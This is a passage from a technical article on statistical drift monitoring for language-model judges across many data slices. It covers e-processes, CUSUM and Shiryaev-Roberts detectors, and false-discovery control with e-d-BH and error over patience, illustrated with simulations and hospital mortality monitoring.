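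False alarms therefore come in runs. If a healthy slice has a false alarm this week, the chance of another next week is about 0.44 instead of 0.05. The proof behind alpha-investing doesn't hold under this kind of dependence on past alarms.

A reused baseline causes a correlation that never fades. If the team estimates the baseline from $n_0$ answers and compares *n* new answers with it every week, each comparison contains the same estimation error. The correlation between any two weeks is then

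$$\frac{n}{n + n_0}.$$

With 200 answers in both samples, the correlation is 0.5, whether the weeks are adjacent or as far apart as January and December. A baseline that is too high by chance will cause false alarms in that slice all year, and one that is too low will hide real falls. Increasing the baseline to 2,000 answers reduces the correlation to 0.09.

### Stopping at the first small p-value

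When a team fixes the sample size in advance, a healthy slice has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or lower. That limit doesn't hold for a monitoring team that looks every week and acts on the first small p-value, because it tends to stop just when chance has made the data look bad. Such a team needs to control the probability that any of its p-values is ever 0.05 or lower.

Researchers often check for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace complaints about this practice to 1940, when the mathematician William Feller noticed it in research on extra-sensory perception. In a later survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to doing it. Researchers can avoid it by committing to a sample size in advance, but a drift monitor has to keep checking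 as data arrive.

How much repeated looks raise the false alarm rate depends on the number of looks and the number of comparisons in each. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) simulates tests of whether an intervention has had an effect, and reports that a test designed for one date kept its error level when applied once but had a false rejection rate of up to 20% when repeated over time.

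In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly ranked one model above another at some point in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test. With one planned look, the same methods made this error in only 3.3% and 3.6% of runs, so the repeated looks caused the increase.

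### E-values and the betting interpretation

An *e-value* is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the e-value is $1/\alpha$ or more with probability at most $\alpha$, so an e-value of 20 justifies an alarm at the 0.05 level.

The usual interpretation is a bet. A gambler who doubts that agreement is still 0.85 starts with one unit of money and bets on each audited answer before seeing whether judge and human match. Let *x* be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The bet multiplies the gambler's money by

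$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(0.85 - x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the stake. With $\lambda = 0.392$, a match multiplies the money by 0.941 and a mismatch by 1.333. If agreement is exactly 0.85, the average factor is 0.85 × 0.941 + 0.15 × 1.333 = 1, so the bet is fair. If agreement is higher, the gambler loses on average. At 0.80, the average factor is 1.02, and the money tends to grow. This stake isn't arbitrary, since the two factors are the likelihood ratios 0.80/0.85 and 0.20/0.15. For a fall to exactly 0.80, no other stake makes the money grow faster in the long run.

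The gambler reinvests everything, so the wealth after *t* answers is the product of the factors so far. This product is an *e-process*, a nonnegative sequence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 at any *stopping time*. A stopping time is a rule for deciding when to stop based only on the data seen so far. The stakes may change from one answer to the next, but each must depend only on earlier answers, because a gambler who could pick the stake after seeing the result would always win.

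*Ville's inequality* makes the e-process safe for repeated looks:

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. The expected wealth under this rule is still at most 1. If the wealth reached $1/\alpha$ with probability greater than $\alpha$, the expected wealth would exceed $\alpha \times 1/\alpha = 1$, which is impossible. The team can therefore look after every answer, for as long as it likes, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm on the slice stays at or below $\alpha$.

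### A wealth path for one slice

Suppose the agreement in one slice has been 0.80 since monitoring began. In six invented weeks of 200 answers each, the bet above gives these results:

| Week | Matches | Factor for the week | Wealth | Alarm in a weekly test at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 2.14 | 2.14 | No |
| 2 | 158 | 12.2 | 26.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 165 | 1.07 | 28.0 | No |
| 4 | 159 | 8.63 | 242 | Yes |
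| 5 | 162 | 3.04 | 734 | No |
| 6 | 156 | 24.5 | 18,000 | Yes |

If this were the team's only slice, it would raise an alarm in week 2, when the wealth passes 20. Weekly Bonferroni for 500 slices would not raise an alarm in any of the six weeks, because it requires 149 or fewer matches in a single week.

The result depends on the stake. If agreement had fallen only to 0.83, a typical week would multiply the wealth by 0.75, and the gambler would slowly go broke despite being right that the judge had got worse, because the stake is too large for so small a fall. Khosravi and Huo found the same problem when they compared six models with similar accuracies. With one fixed stake, their method established 6.5 of the 15 true differences after 5,000 items and only 7.0 after 20,000. When they divided the money among five stakes of different sizes, it established 14.0. Splitting the money five ways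 leaves at least a fifth of the wealth that the best of the five stakes would have produced alone, and making up that difference takes about one extra week in the running example.

Long healthy periods are a bigger problem. A typical healthy week, with 170 matches, multiplies the wealth by 0.19. After ten such weeks the wealth is about 0.00000005, and the gambler must first win back what was lost. Smaller stakes during quiet periods reduce the loss but don't remove the delay.

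GLIDE's monitor has a related weakness because it averages over the whole history. After 20 weeks at 0.85 and four at 0.80, the average is still 0.842. The guide suggests averaging only recent batches, but its proof is for the full history. Methods called e-detectors keep starting new bets, but they limit how often false alarms occur, not the probability of ever having one.

### One threshold for all slices and all weeks

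To cover many slices, the team runs a separate e-process on each and raises the threshold from $1/\alpha$ to $m/\alpha$, where *m* is the number of slices. By Ville's inequality, a healthy slice ever reaches this threshold with probability at most $\alpha/m$. The union bound then gives

$$P(\text{any healthy slice ever reaches } m/\alpha) \le m \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} = \alpha.$$

For 500 slices and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 10,000. The slice in the table exceeds it in week 6. Weekly Bonferroni allows up to 2.6 false alarms a year, while this rule has at most a 5% chance of even one, however long monitoring lasts. This guarantee also holds when the slices share a judge.

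The higher threshold adds less delay than its size suggests, because wealth compounds. At an agreement of 0.80, a typical week multiplies wealth by 6.1, so it takes about 1.7 weeks to reach 20 and 5.1 weeks to reach 10,000. With 1,000 slices instead of 500, it would take less than half a week longer. If the fall is present from the start, the e-process detects it within ten weeks with probability above 0.9, compared with a little over a quarter for weekly Bonferroni. But if ten healthy weeks come first, the typical delay after the fall grows from 5 weeks to about 14.

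### Li's topic monitors

Li tested this design on language-model judges, using two datasets of 1,498 items with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants, scored on five criteria and divided into six topics. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, scored on four criteria and divided into five topics. Each combination of criterion and topic is a cell with its own e-process, so HelpSteer2 has 30 cells and TL;DR has 20. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the alarm thresholds are 300 and 200. Each run had 1,200 items, any change came at item 300, and most results cover 60 runs.

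A cheap judge scored every item, and a stronger judge scored a random sample to correct the cheap one's errors. The cell-level monitors use the stronger judge in place of human judgement, so they treat a fall in its scores as a real loss of quality.

The simulated single-topic drop described earlier affected creative writing in HelpSteer2. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a monitor missed the drop, by the share of items that the strong judge scored.

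| Drop in quality | Share scored by strong judge | Pooled monitor | Separate topic monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Severe | 30% | 58% | 5% |
| Mild | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 100% | 27% |

Because there are more of them, the separate monitors each need more wealth for an alarm than a pooled one, but the undiluted signal more than offsets this. A tolerance makes dilution worse. A fall of 0.24 in one of six equal topics lowers the overall mean by only 0.04, which is within Li's tolerance of 0.05, so a pooled monitor should not raise an alarm, however much data it has. Separate monitors still need enough scores. When the strong judge scored only 10% of items, they missed the mild drop in 98% of runs.

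### The anchor process

To tell worse answers from a harsher judge, Li runs another e-process on his 200 anchor items. Let *y* be the current judge's score for an anchor item, drawn at random each time, and *h* its stored human label, both between 0 and 1. The process tracks the rescaled gap

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

and bets on whether it has moved from its original mean. Each criterion has one gambler betting that the judge has become harsher and one betting that it has become more lenient. With five criteria, that makes ten gamblers and a threshold of 10/0.1 = 100.

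Li compared this process with two older methods on the same anchor scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every observation at the 0.05 level, which he calls the industry default. The other was Page–Hinkley, a classical detector that adds up deviations from the mean. He set its threshold using 60 streams without drift. The detection columns are for a newer, slightly more lenient Gemini judge.

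| Method | False alarms, HelpSteer2 | False alarms, TL;DR | Detection, HelpSteer2 | Detection, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The false alarm columns give the share of drift-free streams with at least one alarm. On streams with drift, the z-test always raised an alarm, but in 16 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 of 60 on TL;DR it did so before the judge had changed. Repeated looks may not explain all of its false alarms, since Li describes no correction for testing several criteria. The z-test was much faster than the e-process, with a median delay of 130 items rather than 498 for the lenient judge on HelpSteer2. Neither method would suit a team that needs an answer within 200 items.

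### Deciding whether the judge or the answers changed

Li combines the two kinds of alarm with a waiting period, which he calls the guard window. If the anchors raise an alarm before the topic monitors do, or within the guard window afterwards, the verdict is that the judge changed. If the topic monitors raise an alarm and the anchors don't raise one before the window ends, the verdict is that the answers got worse. When both have changed, the verdict is meant to be that the judge changed, because scores from a changed judge can't show whether the answers are worse.

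If only the answers have got worse, the anchors are unaffected, and the rule wrongly attributes the drop in scores to the judge with probability at most 0.1, however long the window. The probability of the opposite mistake has no such limit. A harsher judge also lowers the scores of live answers, so the topic monitors may raise an alarm long before the anchors do, and the rule then attributes the drop to the answers even though they haven't got worse.

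This happened in most runs when Li used too few anchors. He lowered all the judge's scores by 0.25, left the answers unchanged and used a guard window of 50 items.

| Dataset | Anchors | Verdict: judge changed | Verdict: answers got worse | Median delay of anchor alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 200, one every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 0 | 120 items |
| HelpSteer2 | 50, one every 20 items | 12 of 60 | 48 | 420 items |
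| TL;DR | 200, one every 5 items | 55 of 60 | 5 | 140 items |
| TL;DR | 50, one every 20 items | 2 of 60 | 58 | 440 items |

With the smaller set, a team would usually have rolled back a healthy model. In the paper's conclusion, Li nevertheless claims that the rule is guaranteed to attribute judge drift to the product no more often than $\alpha$. None of the paper's propositions proves this, and the results with 50 anchors contradict it. Li does prove that this error becomes less likely with more anchors, more frequent scoring or a longer window.

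A longer window did help when he made a real change to the judge with a stricter prompt. With 200 anchors, the number of wrong verdicts on HelpSteer2 fell from 29 of 120 runs to 10 as the window grew from 50 to 300 items. On TL;DR, where the stricter prompt lowered scores further, it fell from 5 to 0. The more lenient Gemini judge never led to a wrong verdict against the answers, but this is weak evidence for the rule because the topic monitors respond only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge can hardly set them off.

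All these changes were sudden and came after only 300 items. Li did not test gradual drift, or drift after months of healthy data, when an e-process may have lost most of its wealth. Li also created the falls in quality artificially, by replacing one topic's answers with answers that the strong judge rated low and the cheap judge rated high. Power still varied greatly between cells. On HelpSteer2, the monitors detected worse answers in every run for some cells and in no runs for others, including all the mathematics cells tested.

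The main limitation for slice-level monitoring is that the anchor process pools all topics. Li assumes that a judge usually changes on all topics at once, and he accepts lower power against a judge that changes on only one. Spreading 200 anchors over the 500 slices of the running example would leave most slices with none. Adding anchors also raises the cost quickly, and the set-up with 200 already costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item.

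### The price compared with a test planned for one date

An e-process has less power on any particular date than a test designed for that date. In the running example with a single slice, after one week the ordinary test has a 0.60 probability of detecting a fall to 0.80, while the e-process has only about a 0.26 probability of having passed 20. After two weeks, a single planned test on all 400 answers has power of about 0.8, and the e-process has about 0.6.

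Holmes and Walker (2026) report a similar gap in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*. In their simulation, a standard test had power of 0.90 and an e-process had 0.44. They say existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice as much data to match a standard test.

Their alternative starts from a test with a planned final sample size. At each look, it calculates the probability that this test will reject at the end if the remaining data come from a healthy process, and stops early when that probability is high enough. The method had power of 0.91 with a maximum sample only about 2% larger than the standard test's. It would suit a four-week check after a scheduled judge update, but not a monitor with no end date.

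The penalty for repeated looks appears much smaller in Khosravi and Huo's work on leaderboards. A *rank confidence sequence* gives every model a set of possible ranks, and with probability at least $1-\alpha$ all the sets contain the true ranks at every look. The method runs an e-process for each claim that one model is better than another. It rules out an ordering of the models once the average wealth against it reaches $1/\alpha$, and reports what the remaining orderings have in common.

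In one simulation with 2,000 items, the new method established 12.79 of 13 true differences on average, compared with 12.98 for standard methods used once. On real results for 20 leading models, standard methods were ahead by up to eight percentage points after a quarter of a benchmark. Halfway through, the new method matched or beat the best standard method on five of six benchmarks.

The two papers are largely consistent. Holmes and Walker chose an effect that the standard test could only just detect reliably, so any loss of efficiency shows. Many of Khosravi and Huo's differences were already clear by the time they compared methods. When they had little data and many comparisons, their method also lost a lot of efficiency. With all 395 models and a quarter of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, it established 19% of the true differences, while a standard method established 35%. A monitor with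 500 slices and 200 labels a week for each is closer to that case.

A test's power on a fixed date also doesn't measure what a team gains by stopping early. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) studies survey experiments in which people choose between profiles that differ in several attributes. For moderate effects, its sequential tests often saved more than 25% of the planned sample on average. When effects were 25% larger than the researchers had planned for, the average saving was over 20%.

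Weekly Bonferroni can detect severe drift sooner than the e-process. If agreement in one of the 500 slices falls to 0.70 in the first week of monitoring, weekly Bonferroni detects the drop that week with probability 0.93, compared with about 0.41 for the e-process. By the end of the second week, both have almost certainly detected it.

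## Monitoring many slices with no end date

A drift monitor usually has no planned end, and most slices stay healthy for most of the time it runs. E-processes work poorly here because the wealth they lose while a slice is healthy delays detection once it degrades. Quality-control engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1920s. Their control charts can detect a late change about as fast as an early one, but every chart eventually raises a false alarm.

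### Average run length

The *average run length* (ARL) of a chart is the expected time to its first false alarm when nothing changes. A weekly test on fresh answers with a false alarm probability of 0.01 has an ARL of 1/0.01 = 100 weeks.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field to two designs. Shewhart's chart raises an alarm when the latest observation falls outside fixed limits, as the weekly tests on fresh samples do, and it can be very slow to detect small changes. Page's *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from successive weeks:

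$$W_t = \max\{0,\ W_{t-1} + \log L_t\}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Here $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable this week's data are if the slice has degraded than if it is healthy. For a fall in agreement from 0.85 to 0.80, it equals the weekly factor in the earlier betting example, about 0.19 in a typical healthy week and 6.1 in a typical degraded one. Healthy weeks lower the sum, but never below zero, so a long healthy period doesn't create a deficit that later evidence of degradation must first make up.

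If the chart raises an alarm when the sum passes $b$, its ARL is at least $e^b$. The expected delay in detecting a real change is roughly

$$\frac{\log(\text{ARL})}{I},$$

where $I$ is the average of $\log L_t$ after the change. As the ARL grows, no method can improve on this leading term. For the fall to 0.80, $I$ is about 1.8 a week, so raising the ARL from 100 weeks to 1,000 delays detection by only about 1.3 weeks.

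An ARL of 100 weeks may sound comfortable for one chart. But if the team resets each chart after an alarm, a healthy chart with this ARL raises a false alarm once every 100 weeks on average, and 500 healthy charts together raise

$$500 \times \frac{1}{100} = 5 \text{ false alarms a week}.$$

To get one false alarm every 100 weeks from the whole system, each chart would need an ARL of 50,000 weeks, or about 960 years. Weekly Bonferroni at 0.05 gives each slice an ARL of at least 10,000 weeks, but the whole system's ARL can be as short as 20 weeks.

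### Why a finite ARL conflicts with the FDR

A team might hope to choose charts with a long but finite ARL and also keep the false discovery rate below 0.05 whenever it reports. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this is impossible. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that no slice ever degrades, and that the expected time to the first alarm is finite.
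2. A waiting time with a finite expectation is itself finite with probability one, so an alarm eventually comes.
3. The team may decide to report at the first alarm. This is a legitimate stopping time, because it depends only on data already seen.
4. Nothing has degraded, so every slice in that report is a false alarm and the false discovery proportion is 1.

The FDR and the familywise error rate at this stopping time are therefore both 1. A longer ARL doesn't lower either rate, because even if the first false alarm takes 10,000 weeks on average, every alarm in that report is still false.

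This describes the worst case, and a service with frequent real drift would do much better. But the stopping rule in step 3 is common, since most teams look at a monitor's output when it raises an alarm.

The argument doesn't rule out FDR control at a *fixed date*. A team could decide in January to report whatever slices are flagged on 30 June. It would then often report nothing, and those empty reports count as zero in the FDR. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 data streams using a procedure by Gandy and Lau, which converts CUSUM values into p-values and runs Benjamini-Hochberg on them at each time. With no change in any stream, the FDR at times 100, 200 and 400 was 0.051, 0.054 and 0.047, close to the target of 0.05. When they instead stopped at the first report, the repeated looks raised the FDR to 0.906.

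A procedure that keeps the ordinary FDR low at every stopping time must have a positive probability of never raising an alarm when nothing changes, so its ARL is infinite. LORD++ meets this condition by testing at ever-stricter levels. Halme and Koivunen describe CUSUM procedures that meet it by raising their thresholds over time, but warn that these procedures can be slow to detect late changes.

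Clinical trials avoid the problem because they end. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) extends Benjamini-Hochberg to data that arrive over time, such as a trial with many outcomes. Its main procedure stops collecting data on an outcome once it has accepted or rejected that outcome's null hypothesis. A monitoring team can't stop testing a slice after accepting that it is healthy, because the slice may degrade next week.

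### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a criterion that allows more error the longer monitoring lasts. They call it *error over patience* (EOP):

$$\text{EOP} = \sup_{\text{changes}}\ \sup_{\tau}\ \frac{\text{error rate at } \tau}{E[\tau]}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a stopping time with a finite expectation, and the two suprema take the worst case over all stopping times and all patterns of change. The error rate can be the FDR, the familywise error rate or the expected number of false alarms. The denominator is the expected monitoring time, called the "patience".

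If the EOP is at most $\alpha$, any stopping rule with an expected duration of at most $B$ weeks has an error rate of at most $\alpha B$. A team that wants an FDR of at most 0.05 for any report within a year therefore sets

$$\alpha = \frac{0.05}{52} \approx 0.00096.$$

The team can still choose when to report after seeing the data. The bound is 0.025 for a rule that always stops within six months, 0.05 within one year and 0.10 within two years. The bound also implies an ARL of at least $1/\alpha$ = 1,040 weeks, or 20 years, for the whole system of 500 slices.

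Unlike the ARL, the guarantee also applies when some slices have degraded. Suppose the team waits until five slices are flagged, but only two ever degrade. At least three of the five alarms are then false, so the false discovery proportion is at least 3/5. Under the EOP bound, the expected wait for five flagged slices is at least 0.6 × 1,040 = 624 weeks.

EOP makes the conflict explicit but does not remove it. After 20 years, its bound on the FDR reaches 1 and no longer restricts anything. The bound also applies to a ratio of two averages, so an early report can still consist entirely of false alarms.

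### E-detectors and the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion

An *e-detector* is a nonnegative process $M_t$ that starts at zero and satisfies

$$E[M_\tau] \le E[\tau]$$

at every stopping time with a finite expectation, as long as the slice is healthy. An e-process must keep its expected value at or below 1 forever, but an e-detector's expected value may grow by 1 a week.

The standard example is the *Shiryaev-Roberts* statistic:

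$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1)\,L_t, \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

In betting terms, the team adds one unit of money to a slice's account each week and stakes the whole balance on that week's answers. If the slice is healthy, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected balance can't exceed the total paid in, which is one unit a week. The statistic therefore satisfies the condition for an e-detector. If the team raises an alarm when the balance reaches $b$, the expected balance at the alarm is at least $b$, so the expected time to a false alarm is at least $b$ weeks.

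The new wealth makes late changes easier to detect. The table shows ten typical healthy weeks followed by the six invented weeks from the earlier wealth path, in which agreement was 0.80.

| Week after the fall | Matches out of 200 | Factor $L_t$ | Shiryaev-Roberts | E-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 2.14 | 2.6 | 0.0000001 |
| 2 | 158 | 12.2 | 44 | 0.0000014 |
| 3 | 165 | 1.07 | 49 | 0.0000015 |
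| 4 | 159 | 8.63 | 430 | 0.000013 |
| 5 | 162 | 3.04 | 1,300 | 0.000039 |
| 6 | 156 | 24.5 | 32,000 | 0.00095 |

The e-process is still far below its starting value of 1 after six bad weeks. The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic settles near 0.23 in typical healthy weeks, so it would be about the same after 100 healthy weeks as after ten. CUSUM behaves similarly, but it uses only the balance from the best starting week instead of the sum of the balances from all starting weeks.

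### Thresholds for 500 slices

Each slice now has its own e-detector. With *K* slices, the e-detector version of Benjamini-Hochberg, called *e-d-BH*, sorts the values from largest to smallest, $M^{[1]} \ge \dots \ge M^{[K]}$, and finds the largest rank *r* for which

$$M^{[r]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha r}.$$

The e-d-BH procedure flags the *r* slices with the largest values. The Bonferroni version, *e-d-Bonferroni*, flags every slice whose value is at least $K/\alpha$. e-d-BH limits the EOP for the FDR, while e-d-Bonferroni limits the EOP for the expected number of false alarms.

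The proof for e-d-BH is short. Suppose it flags *N* slices when the team stops. Each has a value of at least $K/(\alpha N)$, so a false alarm's share of the report, $1/N$, is at most $\alpha M/K$ for that slice. Adding up over the healthy slices and taking expectations gives

$$\text{FDR} \le \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{\text{healthy}} E[M_\tau] \le \frac{\alpha}{K} \cdot K \cdot E[\tau] = \alpha E[\tau].$$

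The slices don't have to be independent, but each slice's bets must be fair given all the data seen so far from every slice, because the decision to stop may depend on data from any slice.

For 500 slices, 52 weeks and a target of 0.05, the threshold at rank *r* is

$$\frac{500 \times 52}{0.05\,r} = \frac{520{,}000}{r}.$$

We can turn this into a delay by treating each week's agreement as roughly normal. With 200 answers, its standard error is about 0.025, so a fall of one standard error takes agreement from 0.85 to about 0.825, and a fall of two takes it to about 0.80. A fall of $\mu$ standard errors adds, on average, $\mu^2/2$ to the log of the evidence each week, which is 0.5 for the smaller fall and 2 for the larger. The delay in weeks is approximately the log of the threshold divided by this rate.

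| Slices flagged together | Threshold | Delay, one standard error | Delay, two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520,000 | 26 weeks | 6.6 weeks |
| 10 | 52,000 | 22 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| 100 | 5,200 | 17 weeks | 4.3 weeks |

These delays are rough averages. For a single slice, the standard deviation is about ten weeks for the smaller fall and two and a half weeks for the larger. The averages also assume that bets are sized for the fall that actually occurs. A bet sized for a fall of two standard errors gains nothing on average if the fall is only one.

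The e-detector detects moderate drift faster than weekly testing does. It takes about seven weeks to detect a fall to 0.80. At the power calculated earlier, weekly Bonferroni would take more than 30 weeks on average. A Bonferroni correction over all the year's tests, which has the same yearly target as the e-detector, would take around five years. Weekly Bonferroni is still faster for a larger fall, to 0.70.

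Teams that report only on fixed dates can use a lower threshold. Dandapanthula and Ramdas divide each value by the number of weeks so far, which turns it into an e-value, and then apply the same rule. The threshold in week *t* becomes $10{,}000\,t/r$, which is 130,000/*r* after 13 weeks and reaches 520,000/*r* only in week 52. This controls the FDR at 0.05 on any date fixed in advance, but not on the date of the first alarm.

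Teams that prefer ordinary FDR control at every stopping time can add less new money each week, for instance $1/(j(j+1))$ units in week *j*, and hold the rest of a single unit in reserve. The balance is then an e-process, and the threshold stays at 10,000/*r*. A later fall takes longer to detect because the bets that start then are smaller. By the same rough calculation, a lone slice that falls to 0.80 would take about 9.5 weeks to flag after one healthy year and about 12 weeks after ten. The delay has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that the stronger guarantee looks practical for drift of this size.

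The guarantees cover the slices flagged at the moment the team stops, not every slice flagged during the year. A slice flagged earlier can drop out of that group if its value falls. The theory also allows only one change per slice, so it doesn't directly apply to a monitor that flags a slice, has it repaired and starts again.

The bets must also be fair for healthy slices, which requires an accurate baseline. If a slice's true agreement is 0.83 but the team estimated it as 0.85, its chart's ARL is on the order of 100 weeks by a standard approximation, instead of at least 520,000. A baseline estimated from 200 answers would be too high by 0.02 or more in about a fifth of slices.

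### Simulations with 100 streams

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the procedures on 100 independent streams of normal data over 400 observations, with a target of 0.05. When a stream changed, its mean moved by half a standard deviation. The threshold for e-d-BH was 800,000/*r*.

In the first experiment, monitoring stopped at the first report. When no stream changed, e-d-BH had an FDR of 0.027, compared with 0.906 for the fixed-time Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Dividing the fixed-time procedure's level by 400 also makes it safe for early stopping. This reduced its FDR to 0.004 but made it slower than e-d-BH. When 50 streams changed at time 101, the adjusted procedure's first report came after about 38 further observations and included 1.75 changed streams on average, compared with 29 observations and 2.05 streams for e-d-BH.

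A first report that lists two of 50 changed streams is of limited help in deciding what to repair. The second experiment therefore ran until a procedure had flagged 80% of the changed streams at the same time. The unadjusted charts in the table account for the length of monitoring but not for the number of streams. The last row shows the rule that divides each value by the elapsed time.

| Procedure | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Observations to find 80% of 10 changes | Observations to find 80% of 50 changes |
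|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted charts | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| E-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| E-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Fixed-time e-value rule | 6% | 77 | 68 |

With ten changes, correcting for 100 streams therefore delays detection by about 24 observations for e-d-BH and about 43 for e-d-Bonferroni. E-d-BH gets faster when more streams change, because each flagged stream lowers the threshold for the others. The fixed-time rule is faster still, and its false alarm rate is only slightly above 5% here, but its guarantee doesn't cover the first alarm.

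These changes are small. If each observation were a week's agreement on 200 answers, agreement would fall from 0.85 to about 0.837, and 85 observations would take more than a year and a half. The simulations also gave the procedures the exact size of the change. In a separate experiment with heavy-tailed data, Dandapanthula and Ramdas used bets that depend only on whether an observation is above or below zero. E-d-BH still found changes sooner than e-d-Bonferroni, and its FDR stayed well below 0.05.

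They also tested a Bayesian procedure that flags streams according to their estimated probability of having changed. It assumed each stream had a 50% chance of ever changing. When the data followed that assumption, its first report came 26 observations after the first change, compared with 53 for e-d-BH, and its FDR was 0.038. When nothing changed, it raised a false alarm in 95% of runs. A team that believes drift is common could detect it much sooner this way, but would risk frequent false alarms if that belief were wrong.

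For independent normal streams, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni have the smallest possible delay to first order as $\alpha$ approaches zero. But this result holds the number of streams fixed and so treats its effect as negligible, when in the running example the 500 slices contribute 6.2 of the 13.2 in the log of the threshold.

### Detecting a change without naming the slices

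For some decisions, such as postponing a judge update, a team may only need to know that at least one slice has degraded. It can often learn this sooner than it can identify which slices degraded.

If an update lowers agreement by one standard error in 100 of the 500 slices, the average over all slices falls by a fifth of a standard error. If the weekly sampling errors are independent, the uncertainty of that average is $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045 standard errors. The fall is therefore about 4.5 times the uncertainty, so a single week's data would usually reveal it, but e-d-BH would need around 17 weeks to identify the affected slices.

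Evidence from other slices helps much less in identifying which slices have degraded. Suppose slices B to J have degraded and we want to know whether A has too. If the slices are independent, the data from B to J have the same distribution whether or not A has degraded, so only A's own data can show whether A belongs on the list. Other slices can lower A's threshold under e-d-BH, but A's own evidence must still reach it. This reasoning assumes that any combination of healthy and degraded slices is possible.

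In a plain average, improvements in some slices can hide losses in others. The *Sum-CUSUM* procedure avoids this by adding up the slices' separate CUSUM values. These are never negative, so a slice that improves contributes nothing instead of offsetting one that gets worse.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared such global alarms with their own procedures on 50 streams, with every threshold set for an ARL of about 1,000 observations. When 25 streams changed by 0.4 standard deviations, Sum-CUSUM raised an alarm after 8 observations on average and e-d-BH after 27. When only five streams changed, the averages were 37 and 44. Sum-CUSUM's lead shrank because the unchanged streams add noise to the sum but no signal. Halme and Koivunen also find that the best way to combine streams depends on how many have changed, which a team seldom knows beforehand.

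The experiment also shows that the ARL doesn't determine the risk of an early false alarm. All the procedures had similar ARLs, but the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 observations ranged from about 0.026 for e-d-BH to about 0.092 for two of the other global methods.

### FDR control in hospital monitoring

English hospital regulators had to monitor many charts with no end date long before anyone monitored language-model judges. In *Statistical issues in the prospective monitoring of health outcomes across multiple units*, Marshall, Best and colleagues (2004) extended control charts from a single process to many hospitals at once and applied them to annual deaths at 169 National Health Service hospital trusts between 1995 and 2000. They used false discovery rates to handle repeated testing over both hospitals and time, and separately allowed for ordinary differences between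 hospitals that adjusting for patient mix doesn't fully remove.

Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe the national system that followed. It tracked deaths in about 1,200 patient groups at 160 trusts, which could mean around 200,000 CUSUM charts. They converted each chart's value into a p-value and first used an FDR procedure to keep false alarms below 10% of all alarms. The procedure's thresholds changed with the data, which made them hard to justify to a general audience. They were usually near 0.001, so the regulator adopted that as a fixed threshold.

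The system generated about 30 alerts a quarter. If 200,000 charts were all healthy, about 200 would be beyond a threshold of 0.001 at any time, so the number of charts in use was probably much smaller. Spiegelhalter and colleagues do mention that the regulator combined some small patient groups.

A fixed threshold gives each chart a finite ARL, so the argument about the first alarm applies here too. The system therefore can't guarantee a low FDR at every stopping time. The regulator could tolerate this because an alert only started a review. Between August 2007 and July 2008 there were 85 alerts. Staff first checked whether differences in record-keeping or patient mix could explain them, then raised 42 of them with the trusts. In 2009–2010, about 30% of the alerts handled led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan.

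Poor baselines can cause many false alarms, and no correction for multiple testing can fix them. After the conviction of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who had murdered more than 200 patients, researchers piloted a system for monitoring death rates among general practitioners. The system adjusted only crudely for risk, so it flagged many blameless doctors, some of them because they looked after elderly patients in care homes. A drift monitor could raise false alarms in the same way if a slice's traffic shifts towards harder questions while its baseline stays the same.

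The opposite mistake happened at the Mid Staffordshire trust, which had been triggering alarms for several outcomes since mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed the alarms on how it coded its records, but an investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality, particularly among emergency admissions.

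## Slices that overlap or share a judge

Bonferroni's guarantee holds no matter how the results from different slices are related. The proofs given earlier for Benjamini-Hochberg and LORD assume independent p-values, which slices of one service rarely produce. Slices can contain the same answers, the team may compare every slice with the same baseline, and a single judge scores everything.

### Three sources of dependence

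Teams often want results for whole task types and user groups as well as for their intersections. In the running example, that makes 50 + 10 + 500 = 560 tests a week, and each audited answer counts in three of them. With 200 answers in each intersection, a task type has 2,000 answers and a user group has 10,000. Suppose agreement falls from 0.85 to 0.70 for legal questions from new users and stays the same everywhere else.

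| Test | Answers | Agreement after the fall | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
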